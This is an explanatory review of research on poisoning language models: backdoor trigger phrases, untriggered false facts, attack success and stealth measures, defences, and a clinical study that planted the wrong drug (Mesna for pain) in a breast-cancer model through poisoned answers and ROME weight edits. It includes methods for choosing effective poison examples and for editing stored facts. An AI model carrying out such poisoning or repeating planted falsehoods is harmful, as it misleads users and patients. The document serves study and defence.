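# Poisoned medical and web training data: trigger phrases, systematic errors and misinformation in language models

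## How poisoned text and trigger phrases change a language model

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from training text, most of it copied from the public web, and the content of that text shapes its output. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves, for example by producing a wrong fact, a slanted product recommendation or gibberish.

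Data poisoning is older than large language models. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) trace its first use against deep neural networks, which include language models, to a 2017 experiment. Training pictures of stop signs with stickers on them taught an image classifier to misread signs that carried one. They found 65 papers that apply the idea to language models, many of them about backdoors. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the user's input contains its trigger, usually a chosen word or phrase. Untriggered poisoning makes the model repeat a falsehood whenever someone asks about the topic, without a trigger phrase.

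### Where outside text enters

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model goes through a huge body of text, predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct next token more probable. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

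The Olmo models, whose developers publish their training data, show roughly how much text each stage of training uses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, 150 billion for a middle stage on selected text, and 45 billion for all the fine-tuning that followed.

The pretraining corpus is the part of the training data that outsiders can reach most easily. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, learned from web pages, academic papers, program code and Wikipedia, and in its middle stage also from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a website with text. Web text is also used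 after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, of which 22.5 per cent came from a filtered selection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and companies often check them by hand, but they still contain text from strangers. Of the 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning set, 302,406 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Companies also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate such a contractor, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of planting text on the web. When a hospital or firm downloads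 a model and fine-tunes it on its own records, the records, the downloaded model or both may be poisoned.

### How a backdoor forms

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) gives a harmless example by fine-tuning a small model to answer questions about capital cities. Users sometimes include a guess, and the model learns to answer correctly even when the guess is wrong. For example, it learns to answer Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito. Khilar puts a meaningless phrase, "Quartz ledger", in front of a fraction of the training questions. For those questions only, the target answer agrees with the user's guess, right or wrong.

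The training procedure stays the same. For each example, the program measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target answer: the less probable the target seemed, the larger the error. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes backdoor training as this ordinary objective applied to a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. If x is a question, y the correct answer, t the trigger phrase and z the planted answer, the quantity that training lowers is

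total error = − Σ log P(y | x) over clean examples − Σ log P(z | t + x) over poisoned examples

Nothing in the sum marks an example as poisoned. At the start, a model that answers Lima makes large errors on the poisoned questions. Agreeing with every user's guess would lower those errors but raise the error on the far more numerous clean questions. Only the phrase reliably separates the two groups, so weight changes that tie "Quartz ledger" to agreement lower the error on the poisoned questions and barely raise it on the clean ones. The countries and guesses vary between poisoned examples, but the phrase and the agreement stay constant, so each example strengthens the link between them. Almost no clean examples weaken the link, because the phrase rarely occurs in clean text.

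Two conditions describe the finished model M. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) states them for models that sort text into classes:

M(t + x) = z (planted output when the trigger is present)

M(x) = y (normal output otherwise)

For a model that writes free text, the equals sign is too strong and "usually outputs" would be nearer.

A trigger phrase is an extreme case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a simple cue that happened to predict the right output in training. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors" that models of program code learn from biased data that no attacker has tampered with. An odd phrase that reliably produces an odd answer is therefore weak evidence of sabotage on its own.

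Experiments with image classifiers suggest that the shortcut is easy to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), error fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones under all nine attacks tested. *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests that this happens because the poisoned examples all push the weights towards the same output, whereas clean examples push them in many directions. It also reports exceptions, in which the model took longer to learn the poisoned examples but still learned the backdoor thoroughly.

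The effect of a trigger phrase inside a language model is easiest to see in Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 99 per cent. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) swapped internal signals between runs with the real phrase and runs with similar fake ones, and found that the model detects the phrase within the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of its layers. A separate analysis, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), found that attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, process the phrase's tokens in order and combine them into a single signal.

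Lasnier and colleagues then listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the choice of language in ordinary text. Heads on both lists made up 18% to 43% of all the heads listed, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. So the trigger phrase seems to work largely by activating parts of the model that already controlled its choice of language. But switching language is a harmless behaviour that the model had already learned well, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts.

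### Poisoning without a trigger phrase

Suppose now that the training text contains many sentences with the right capital of a country and a growing number with the wrong one, and no odd phrase in either. The two cities compete for the same place in the same sentence. Each false example moves some probability from the right city to the wrong one, and since no cue separates the false sentences from the true, the shift shows whenever anybody asks. The model's leaning can be written as

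preference = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

Once this number drops below zero, the model favours the falsehood.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, used this measure to follow Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters through a further round of pretraining. The text covered 52 items from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, with a true and a false version of each. When a tenth of the examples were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The rate was 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and above 55 per cent when nine tenths or more were. Answers tended to stay stable for long stretches and then flip rapidly. These proportions are a poor guide to the open web, because the training text contained only statements about the chosen items, and no outsider controls a tenth of everything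 written on a well-known fact. An obscure topic has few true statements to compete with false ones, so the balance there could be quite different.

Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic mixture. They pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data. Some of the poison was invented dialogues in which the answers always favoured one product over another or always got a factual comparison wrong. The effect survived the fine-tuning, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California. They stress that such an attack can affect any user who asks about the topic, whereas a backdoor affects only those whose input contains the trigger.

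The practical difference between triggered and untriggered poisoning depends on how common the trigger is. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a string of rare characters with a company's name inside a file path. The rare string has no effect until an attacker places it where the model will process it, whereas the file path appears in the victim's own request. A backdoor triggered by an everyday word would affect people who use that word in much the same way as untriggered poisoning.

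### Why a systematic error is harder to notice

All language models make scattered mistakes, but a systematic error is the same kind of wrong output recurring under the same condition. Asking a model a question five times and keeping the most common answer removes most scattered mistakes, and averaging over many questions also guards against them. Neither method helps with systematic errors. If the falsehood is in the model's weights, someone who asks five times is likely to get it every time and trust it more.

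An average score can also hide a systematic error. Suppose a test has one question on each of 1,000 topics. A model that gives wrong answers at random to 2 per cent of the questions scores 98 per cent, and so does a model that is right on 980 topics and always wrong on the other 20. With the second model, every patient who asks the same question about one of those 20 topics gets the same wrong answer, and a doctor who compares their answers will be reassured to find that they agree. The error can also carry over into other tasks the model is used for, such as summarising notes or supporting a decision, where no one may see the original claim.

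A model exposed to false text does not necessarily sound less certain. In experiments by Churina and colleagues, roughly 25 to 35 per cent of answers were unclear regardless of how much of the text was false. As the share of false text rose, false answers mainly replaced correct ones.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capitals. Its score fell by 4.39 points on a broad exam of 14,042 questions and by 12 points on the exam's global facts section. They also trained a control model that differed only in that the planted statements were true. The poisoned model's overall score was 0.31 points below the control's, a gap within the range of chance. Most of the overall loss therefore came from the extra training itself, and the overall score gave almost no sign that one model had learned false capitals.

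Even a very large test may contain no question that reveals a backdoor. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits the trigger, including its colon, into four tokens. A tester who knows nothing about the trigger would therefore face about six quintillion possible four-token sequences.

### Dose, success and stealth

Researchers report the dose of poison as either a number of documents or a share of the training tokens, and the same dose can look large or tiny depending on the measure. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. That was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for their 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on far more clean text. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, the attacker must plant more text as the corpus grows,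 so 0.1 per cent of a trillion-token corpus would be a billion tokens.

The attack success rate says how often the trigger works:

attack success rate = triggered test inputs that produce the planted output ÷ all triggered test inputs

Researchers define the planted output differently, so rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable. Hu and colleagues gave their models 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the planted command. By this measure, their largest model reached 92.7 per cent with the file-path trigger and 10.5 per cent with the rare string. A single attempt would succeed less often. For their untriggered attack, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its rival, which is a less demanding test than requiring the model to write the falsehood.

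Stealth here means that a poisoned model scores normally on clean tests, though Fendley and colleagues warn that researchers also use the word for poison that is hard to spot in the data. The usual measure is clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. Khilar's backdoored models have an attack success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, the same as before the poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the unpoisoned one. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model still behaves normally. It measures how specific the backdoor is to its trigger.

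When poisoning doesn't depend on a trigger phrase, a tester who asks about the right topic can see the falsehood. The poisoning can still go unnoticed because there are many topics that nobody thinks to check.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood that was not in its training data. Many assistants use retrieval, in which a search tool fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question, and the model composes its answer from them. Tian and Rizoiu report that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. They classify the incident as a failure in the choice of sources. *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), likewise distinguishes data poisoning, which acts mainly during pretraining and fine-tuning, from corrupted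 documents in a retrieval system, which act when someone uses the model.

Falsehoods that a model retrieves through search need different remedies from those it learns in training. A retrieved falsehood can reach users as soon as a search tool finds the page, often with a link that lets them check the source. It tends to disappear when the page is removed or the search tool ranks it lower. A falsehood learned in training appears only in models trained after it was published, comes without a source, and stays in the weights after the page is gone. An investigator can tell the two apart by switching off the search tool and asking again, or by checking whether the false page is older than the model's training data. The same page can also cause both problems, since a page that a search tool fetches today may be in next year's training corpus.

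The routes can also combine. Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoored model that outputs gibberish when it retrieves a web page containing the trigger. Taking the page down would stop the gibberish but leave the backdoor in the weights, so another page with the trigger could activate it again.

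## The 2023 study in which one phrase caused errors across many tasks

Das, Amini and Wu (2024) write in *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* that attackers can use poisoned examples with trigger phrases to manipulate a model's predictions, "potentially inducing systemic errors in LLMs". Their paper is a survey and does not test this claim experimentally, and the passage does not define "systemic errors". The passage cites several studies, including *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same phrase in its introduction and reports experiments against which the claim can be checked.

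### What the survey counts as a backdoor and as poisoning

Das and colleagues sort attacks by goal into privacy attacks, which extract private data, and security attacks, which make a model malfunction. They list backdoor attacks and data poisoning attacks as separate types of security attack and define both in the usual way. Following an earlier survey, they divide backdoor attacks into four subtypes, according to whether the trigger is in the input text, the surrounding prompt, an instruction, or the worked examples in a prompt.

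Data poisoning and backdoor attacks overlap heavily. Both involve poisoned training data, and the survey's account of data poisoning includes attacks with trigger phrases. Das and colleagues classify the 2023 study as data poisoning, although its models misbehave only when a trigger is present, which fits the definition of a backdoor. They give the same label to AgentPoison, which plants text in a retrieval system's document store and requires no training. The survey's labels therefore don't show whether an error needs a trigger, or whether it comes from the model's weights or from a fetched document.

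The survey's warnings about medicine stand in a different section and concern different causes. There Das and colleagues report the view that hospitals should not yet build language models into health care. One reason is that models trained on unfiltered web text may absorb misinformation and recommend the wrong treatment. Another is that they may answer the same question differently each time, which is close to the opposite of a systematic error. A separate warning about misinformation mostly concerns hallucination, in which a model produces fluent statements that have no basis. Neither warning mentions trigger phrases, so the survey offers no evidence that a trigger can cause systematic medical errors. (A separate 2024 paper, whose first author is also named Das, did poison a clinical model, using breast cancer as its test case.)

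### How the Berkeley team planted the phrase

By early 2023, developers were gathering fine-tuning data from many strangers. OpenAI collected its customers' requests, and the organisers of Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of language tasks, encouraged anyone to submit datasets. Wan and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what a malicious contributor could do with 50 to 500 examples and no access to the model. They acknowledged that OpenAI trained on only a small fraction of the requests it received, so any one person's examples would probably never reach the model.

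The researchers tested Tk-Instruct, then a leading open instruction-tuned model, in versions from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Tk-Instruct is T5, an older language model, fine-tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions.

In the first experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half were for classifying texts as positive or negative, and half for classifying them as toxic or not. The researchers put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets and left the other five clean. One hundred poisoned examples made up roughly 2 per cent of the training set, a far larger share than in the pretraining attacks, but still few enough for one person to write.

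The main trigger was "James Bond", an arbitrary stand-in for a politician or a product. The attack was meant to make the model give any text containing that name the favourable label for the task, such as "positive", "not toxic" or "not a threat". In the "dirty-label" version, the poisoned examples were negative texts labelled positive. In the "clean-label" version, every label was correct, so a person checking the data would find nothing wrong.

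To choose the examples, the team reasoned from a much simpler classifier, one that gives each phrase a weight and adds the weights up. When such a classifier trains on a text labelled positive, the text raises the weight of the trigger phrase in proportion to

number of times the phrase occurs × (1 − P(positive | text))

The second factor is the classifier's error. Training on a text that the classifier already rates as positive barely changes the weight, whereas a text that it rates as strongly negative changes the weight a lot. Wan and colleagues therefore searched existing datasets for texts that scored high on both factors. They estimated the probability with a separate instruction-tuned model because the attacker cannot see the real model.

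This selection increased errors on some new tasks but not others. With 100 dirty-label examples, randomly chosen texts caused errors on 83.8 per cent of inputs in new sentiment tasks, compared with 69.2 per cent for the selected texts. In new toxicity tasks, the random texts caused errors on 37.7 per cent of inputs and the selected texts on 70.7 per cent. Selection helped the errors spread to tasks less similar to the poisoned ones.

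### Error rates with and without the phrase

The team tested the models on thirteen datasets not used in training. Four contained product reviews, food reviews and tweets, and nine covered hate speech, threats, insults and similar material. From each dataset they took texts with the unfavourable label, replaced names with "James Bond", and counted how often the models labelled the altered texts favourably.

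At the higher doses, the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models gave the wrong label almost every time, averaged over the thirteen datasets. The clean-label attack was weaker and needed at least 100 examples to work, but it still caused errors on more than half of the inputs:

| Poisoned examples | Labels in the poison | Wrong labels on inputs with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | false | 92.8% |
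| 100 | correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | correct | 77.6% |

The same number of examples did not always have the same effect. When Wan and colleagues compared selected texts with random ones, the selected texts averaged about 70 per cent, well below the 92.8 per cent in the table. They do not say which model size they used for that comparison, and they report that results varied between training runs.

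On test inputs without the phrase, the poisoned models were as accurate as before. The text of the study does not report how often a clean model mislabels the same inputs with "James Bond" inserted, which is needed to judge how much damage the poison did. A later experiment with a similar design and newer models found an error rate of about 20 per cent for a phrase that nobody had planted. If that rate is a fair guide, the dirty-label poison accounts for about 70 percentage points of the error rate.

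Other phrases, including "Apple iPhone" and the name of an academic conference, also became favourable signals. A hundred examples were enough to make even the insult "this talentless actor" a favourable signal, overriding what the model had learned about the phrase in pretraining. When the team reversed the attack and made "James Bond" a negative signal, the error rate was 81 per cent.

These are systematic errors in the strict sense. A website that used such a model to screen comments would let through threats and abuse that contained the name. Its staff would have little reason to suspect the model, since it would still catch the others.

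### Broken output on 119 further tasks

The second experiment covered tasks with free-text answers, such as summarising, rewriting a question or giving a passage a title. Wan and colleagues trained the models on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested them on 119 others, from categories not used in training. They describe errors across "hundreds" of held-out tasks, but their set-up contains only 119. They poisoned 5 to 20 examples in each of 2 to 72 training tasks.

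The planted answer in the poisoned examples was either a random word or the trigger phrase itself, depending on the version, so the examples taught no false fact. Using the phrase as the answer was more damaging, lowering scores by 39.3 points on average, compared with 20.0 for random words. On question rewriting, the score fell by almost 70 points on a scale that measures overlap with a reference answer. Although trained to repeat the phrase, the models often produced a single character or stopped immediately. With the phrase in the input, the average answer was 2.0 characters long, compared with 27.3 for a clean model.

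The experiment includes a clean model as a baseline. Adding the phrase lowered even this model's score by 8.1 points, because putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. Without the phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.24.

Both experiments fit the survey's phrase "systemic errors", but one kind of error is much easier for users to notice. Anyone who asks for a summary and receives one letter knows that something has failed, whereas a wrong "not a threat" looks the same as a correct one. The study found obvious errors across many kinds of task, but found hard-to-notice errors only where the model chose between a favourable and an unfavourable label. It did not test whether a trigger can make a model state a falsehood the attacker chose in fluent prose, which would be more worrying for medicine.

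### Why the error reached tasks that nobody had poisoned

An instruction-tuned model uses the same weights for every task and receives each task as a written instruction followed by an input. If training links "James Bond" to favourable labels in film reviews, that link is still in the weights when the model judges whether a text is a threat. Developers use instruction tuning because it transfers skills to new tasks, and Wan and colleagues argue that it transfers the effects of poisoned data in the same way.

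Their best evidence for this comes from spreading a fixed amount of poison over different numbers of tasks. They kept the total at 756 examples:

- With 2 poisoned tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that the clean model lost.
- With 18 poisoned tasks, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run.
- With 36 poisoned tasks, it was between 42.9 and 46.0 points in every run.

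A likely explanation is that a model trained on the strange answers in only two tasks can learn them as a peculiarity of those tasks. When they appear in 36 tasks, the phrase is the only thing the poisoned examples share, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the phrase alone. A data collector could therefore make this attack much less reliable by accepting only a few datasets from each contributor.

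The team did not look inside the models to confirm the explanation. Later researchers did so for Gaperon, a set of models in which a Latin phrase switches the output language, and their results partly fit it. Lasnier and colleagues found that the attention heads shared by the trigger and ordinary French or German produced similar signals for both, while signals for different languages had little in common. Such sharing would help an error spread. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the trigger's signal travels through the middle of the network separately from ordinary language processing and joins it only in the last layer. A defender who searches the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss the trigger. *LLM Forensics* adds that detecting a trigger inside a model and controlling the behaviour it sets off are separate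 problems.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In the first experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. The error rate hardly changed between 3 and 11 billion parameters, but it was already close to 100 per cent. The clean-label attack showed a similar trend, with an error rate of only 24.8 per cent in the smallest model. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given error rate. Wan and colleagues called the trend alarming because it suggested that the danger would increase as models got larger.

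The second experiment had the opposite result, with the smallest model losing 36.9 points and the largest 25.0. The study therefore supports the claim that larger models are easier to poison for favourable and unfavourable labels, but contradicts it for broken output. Das and colleagues do not mention this difference when they cite the study as evidence that language models are becoming more vulnerable to poisoning.

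Later work has not produced a single rule for how model size affects susceptibility either. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible on average, though Google's Gemma 2 family was probably an exception. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor during pretraining stayed nearly constant as models grew.

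### What the defences cost

The attack succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time against the 3-billion-parameter model poisoned with 100 dirty-label examples. Wan and colleagues tried two kinds of defence on this model.

One defence was to filter the data. A poisoned example contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere, so the model's error on it tends to be high. The team trained a model for two epochs (passes through the data), ranked all the examples by error and deleted the 6.3 per cent with the highest error. This removed half of the poison, but on a training set of about 5,000 examples it meant deleting more than 300 to remove 50 poisoned ones. When the team retrained the model on the rest, the attack succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 3.0 per cent lower.

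The filter's effectiveness depends heavily on how long the model has been fine-tuned. With a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, the team would have had to delete 22.4 per cent of the data to remove half of the poison. After six epochs the figure was 53.2 per cent, no better than deleting examples at random, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones. Someone who does not know whether the data contains poison has no obvious way to choose when to apply the filter.

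The other defence was to limit how much the model learned, which the team called reducing its effective capacity. Their models learned the clean tasks sooner than the poison, whose effect grew most between the third and sixth epochs. Researchers had usually seen the reverse in image classifiers, which learned the poisoned examples first. This may be because an insult labelled as praise contradicts most of the other training examples, while a meaningless sticker on a picture doesn't contradict any.

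| Defence | Attack success | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Delete the 6.3% of examples with the highest error | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two epochs instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Learn at a tenth of the usual rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping early gave the strongest protection, though filtering reduced accuracy less. If a clean model would also mislabel about a fifth of these texts, little of the attack's effect remains at 21.4 per cent. Wan and colleagues describe the protection as moderate, which seems fair; Das and colleagues, citing the same results, call it minimal. A developer has to accept a less accurate model every time to guard against an attack that may never happen. Stopping early also weakened the clean-label attack, but Wan and colleagues tested the filter only on false labels. According to a later group at Cambridge, filtering does not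 work against clean-label poison because it changes the meaning of the text so little.

### Several triggers in one model

Other researchers soon used the same method to plant different behaviours. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) poisoned a small fraction of the instruction data to make models insert chosen content into their answers or refuse requests too often.

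In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues at Cambridge (2025) extended the Berkeley experiment. They used the same data source, false labels and mix of sentiment and toxicity tasks, but replaced Tk-Instruct with three newer models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They planted three phrases, each in 150 examples (3 per cent of the data), first in separate models and then together in one model. A fourth phrase, "Tom Jerry", appeared in no training example and served as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels when each phrase was planted alone and when all three were planted together.

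| Phrase in the input | Llama 3.2 (3B), alone / together | Gemma 2 (2B), alone / together | Qwen 2.5 (3B), alone / together |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5 / 88.2 | 98.6 / 98.8 | 89.1 / 89.1 |
| Martin King | 90.1 / 90.2 | 95.9 / 96.5 | 90.9 / 92.3 |
| Paris France | 91.7 / 91.5 | 94.4 / 94.9 | 91.2 / 90.7 |
| Tom Jerry (not planted) | 19.9 / 21.0 | 20.1 / 21.7 | 18.8 / 18.4 |

The phrases did not interfere with each other, and the baseline hardly changed. A defender who finds one trigger therefore cannot assume that it is the only one. But adding triggers required more poisoned examples (450 for three phrases, or 9 per cent of the data), which gives a filter more to find.

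The study also shows that a trigger can work when it is incomplete or interrupted by other words. In further runs with Llama, a model that had learned only "James Bond" as a trigger gave the wrong label 86.8 per cent of the time for the full name and 42.7 per cent for "James" alone, still twice the baseline. Two unrelated words between the names cut the rate to 50 per cent. When the group planted several phrases that the model represents in similar ways, "James" alone reached 70.9 per cent, and the full trigger still worked 86.4 per cent of the time with twenty words in the middle. Sivapiromrat and colleagues think this helps the attacker, who can scatter the trigger through a long text. However, ordinary users or testers are also more likely to accidentally set off a backdoor that responds to so many variants.

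To repair the Llama model, the group compared its weights with those of a clean one. The largest changes were in the layer that turns tokens into numbers and in the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The group reset all the feed-forward layers to their values before fine-tuning and retrained them on the same data without the poison. Attack success fell from 90.3 to 26.8 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent after retraining the whole model. The method saves some computation because it retrains only about two thirds of the parameters, but it requires a clean copy of the training data, and an owner who has one could train again from the start.

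All of these tests used small models and simple labels. Sivapiromrat and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly because vulnerability rose with model size in the first Berkeley experiment. In the second experiment, vulnerability fell as size increased, so their expectation is less certain for tasks with free-text answers.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) extends the work on several triggers beyond labels. It describes models with eight backdoors, two each for switching the language, changing the tone, forcing a fixed sentence and changing the letter case. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others, because an owner who knows of only one trigger would benefit if removing that backdoor weakened the rest.

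## The breast cancer study of a poisoned clinical model

The Berkeley experiments left open whether an attacker can make a model state a chosen falsehood in fluent medical prose. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model that answers questions about breast cancer, in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and later in the proceedings of the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium. Its first author, Avisha Das, was at Mayo Clinic Arizona, and it shares no authors with the security survey that Das, Amini and Wu wrote in the same year.

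### BioGPT and the Mayo Clinic notes

The Mayo team attacked BioGPT, an open model for biomedical text released in 2022. BioGPT uses the architecture of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and has well under a billion parameters, so it was already small and dated when the study appeared.

The team collected the clinical notes of 26,692 patients diagnosed with breast cancer between 2013 and 2022. They kept the notes about treatment and care planning, removed identifying details with an open-source program, and fine-tuned BioGPT on 65,000 of these notes. They then had two clean models, the public BioGPT and the version fine-tuned on Mayo's notes. They attacked each model in two ways, producing four altered models.

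For the test, the team consulted an oncology expert and wrote 44 questions with correct answers. The questions covered treatments for each stage of breast cancer and remedies for side effects such as pain, nausea and anxiety. Many questions have several correct answers, and the answers have synonyms, so the list grew to 1,936 question-answer pairs, an average of 44 per question. The test therefore covers far fewer topics than 1,936 separate questions would.

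The team also chose wrong answers to plant. Their main example is a question about which medicines treat pain after breast cancer treatment. Tylenol (paracetamol) is a correct answer, but the altered model instead names Mesna, which is not a painkiller but a drug that protects the bladder from toxic by-products of certain chemotherapy drugs.

### Fine-tuning on answers that name the wrong drug

For the first attack, the team used AutoPoison, which Shu and colleagues had developed a year earlier. A second language model writes fluent answers that contain the attacker's chosen word, and the attacker pairs them with ordinary questions. The victim model then trains on these pairs in the usual way. Both teams used GPT-3.5 to write the answers.

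Shu and colleagues planted the brand name McDonald's in 1 to 10 per cent of a set of 52,000 training examples, then tested the models on about 15,000 questions from a different source. The name appeared more often as the share of poisoned examples rose, and larger models learned to use it more readily. When asked for famous Swedish companies, one model listed McDonald's first. Llama 2 was harder to poison than two older models of similar size when up to 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. An invented brand name appeared more often than McDonald's, perhaps because the model had no earlier associations with it.

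Both papers call their poisoned examples "clean-label", but they use the term more loosely than the Berkeley team did. In both, it means only that the answers are grammatical and make sense as replies. An answer that recommends Mesna for pain can meet that standard and still be false. A pharmacist who checked the training data could spot the error, but a filter that looks for garbled text would probably miss it.

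### Rewriting a stored fact

The second attack used rank-one model editing (ROME) instead of poisoned training data. Meng, Bau and colleagues devised ROME to study where a model stores facts, and presented it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 true statements to find where it stores such facts. They scrambled the model's internal signal for the subject of each statement, which lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal signal at a time to its original value. Restoring a single signal in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the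 feed-forward layers.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat one weight matrix in such a layer, W, as a lookup table. The incoming signal for a subject is a key, k, and the product Wk is the information stored under that key. To change a fact, the editor computes the subject's key k\* and finds a value v\* that makes the model name the new object. The edit then changes the matrix as follows:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

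Multiplying the new matrix by k\* cancels the fraction and gives v\*, so the subject now leads to the new object. C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. It steers the change away from directions that other subjects commonly use, so most other facts stay unchanged. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

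After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time in a test on 10,000 statements. The method changes one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris will not necessarily mention it when someone asks about the city's sights.

Das and colleagues used ROME to replace the link between pain and Tylenol with one between pain and Mesna. Pain is a much broader subject than the Space Needle, and the team's list of correct answers for cancer pain also includes ibuprofen, stretching and exercise. Editing one link might leave the other remedies in place, or it might change unrelated statements about pain. The paper does not test for either effect.

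Although the paper presents both attacks as data poisoning, they require different kinds of access. Someone who contributes fine-tuning data could carry out the first attack without access to the model. The second requires a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered copy to users.

### A "trigger word" that appears in the answer

The Mayo paper defines a backdoor in the usual way, but the "trigger word" in its experiments is Mesna, the word the model is supposed to output. The user's question about pain contains no unusual phrase, so by the usual definitions the attack is content injection, a form of untriggered poisoning, not a backdoor.

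*BadCLM* describes a real backdoor in a clinical model that predicts from a patient's notes whether the patient will die in hospital. The predictions are wrong when the notes contain a chosen trigger and accurate otherwise.

Searching users' questions for strange phrases would therefore not reveal the Mesna attack, but asking the model about pain would, as long as the tester knew the right answer.

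### How often the planted word appeared

The Mayo team measured success by counting how often the planted term appeared in the models' answers. They report the results only in a bar chart, without exact figures, for four planted terms: benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives), Mesna, excisional biopsy and cryotherapy. According to the team, the poisoned versions of BioGPT produced these terms much more often than the clean versions did.

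It is hard to say how large the difference in frequency is. Das and colleagues describe the measure as a percentage of answers, but the axis of their chart runs from 0 to 250, so the bars are probably raw counts. They do not report how many answers each count comes from, so the counts cannot be converted into a success rate.

The chart shows one pair of bars for the poisoned models and one for the clean models, and the text links the higher counts to fine-tuning on poisoned answers. The paper gives no separate count for the models altered with ROME, and the only direct evidence that the planted word appeared in their output is one printed answer.

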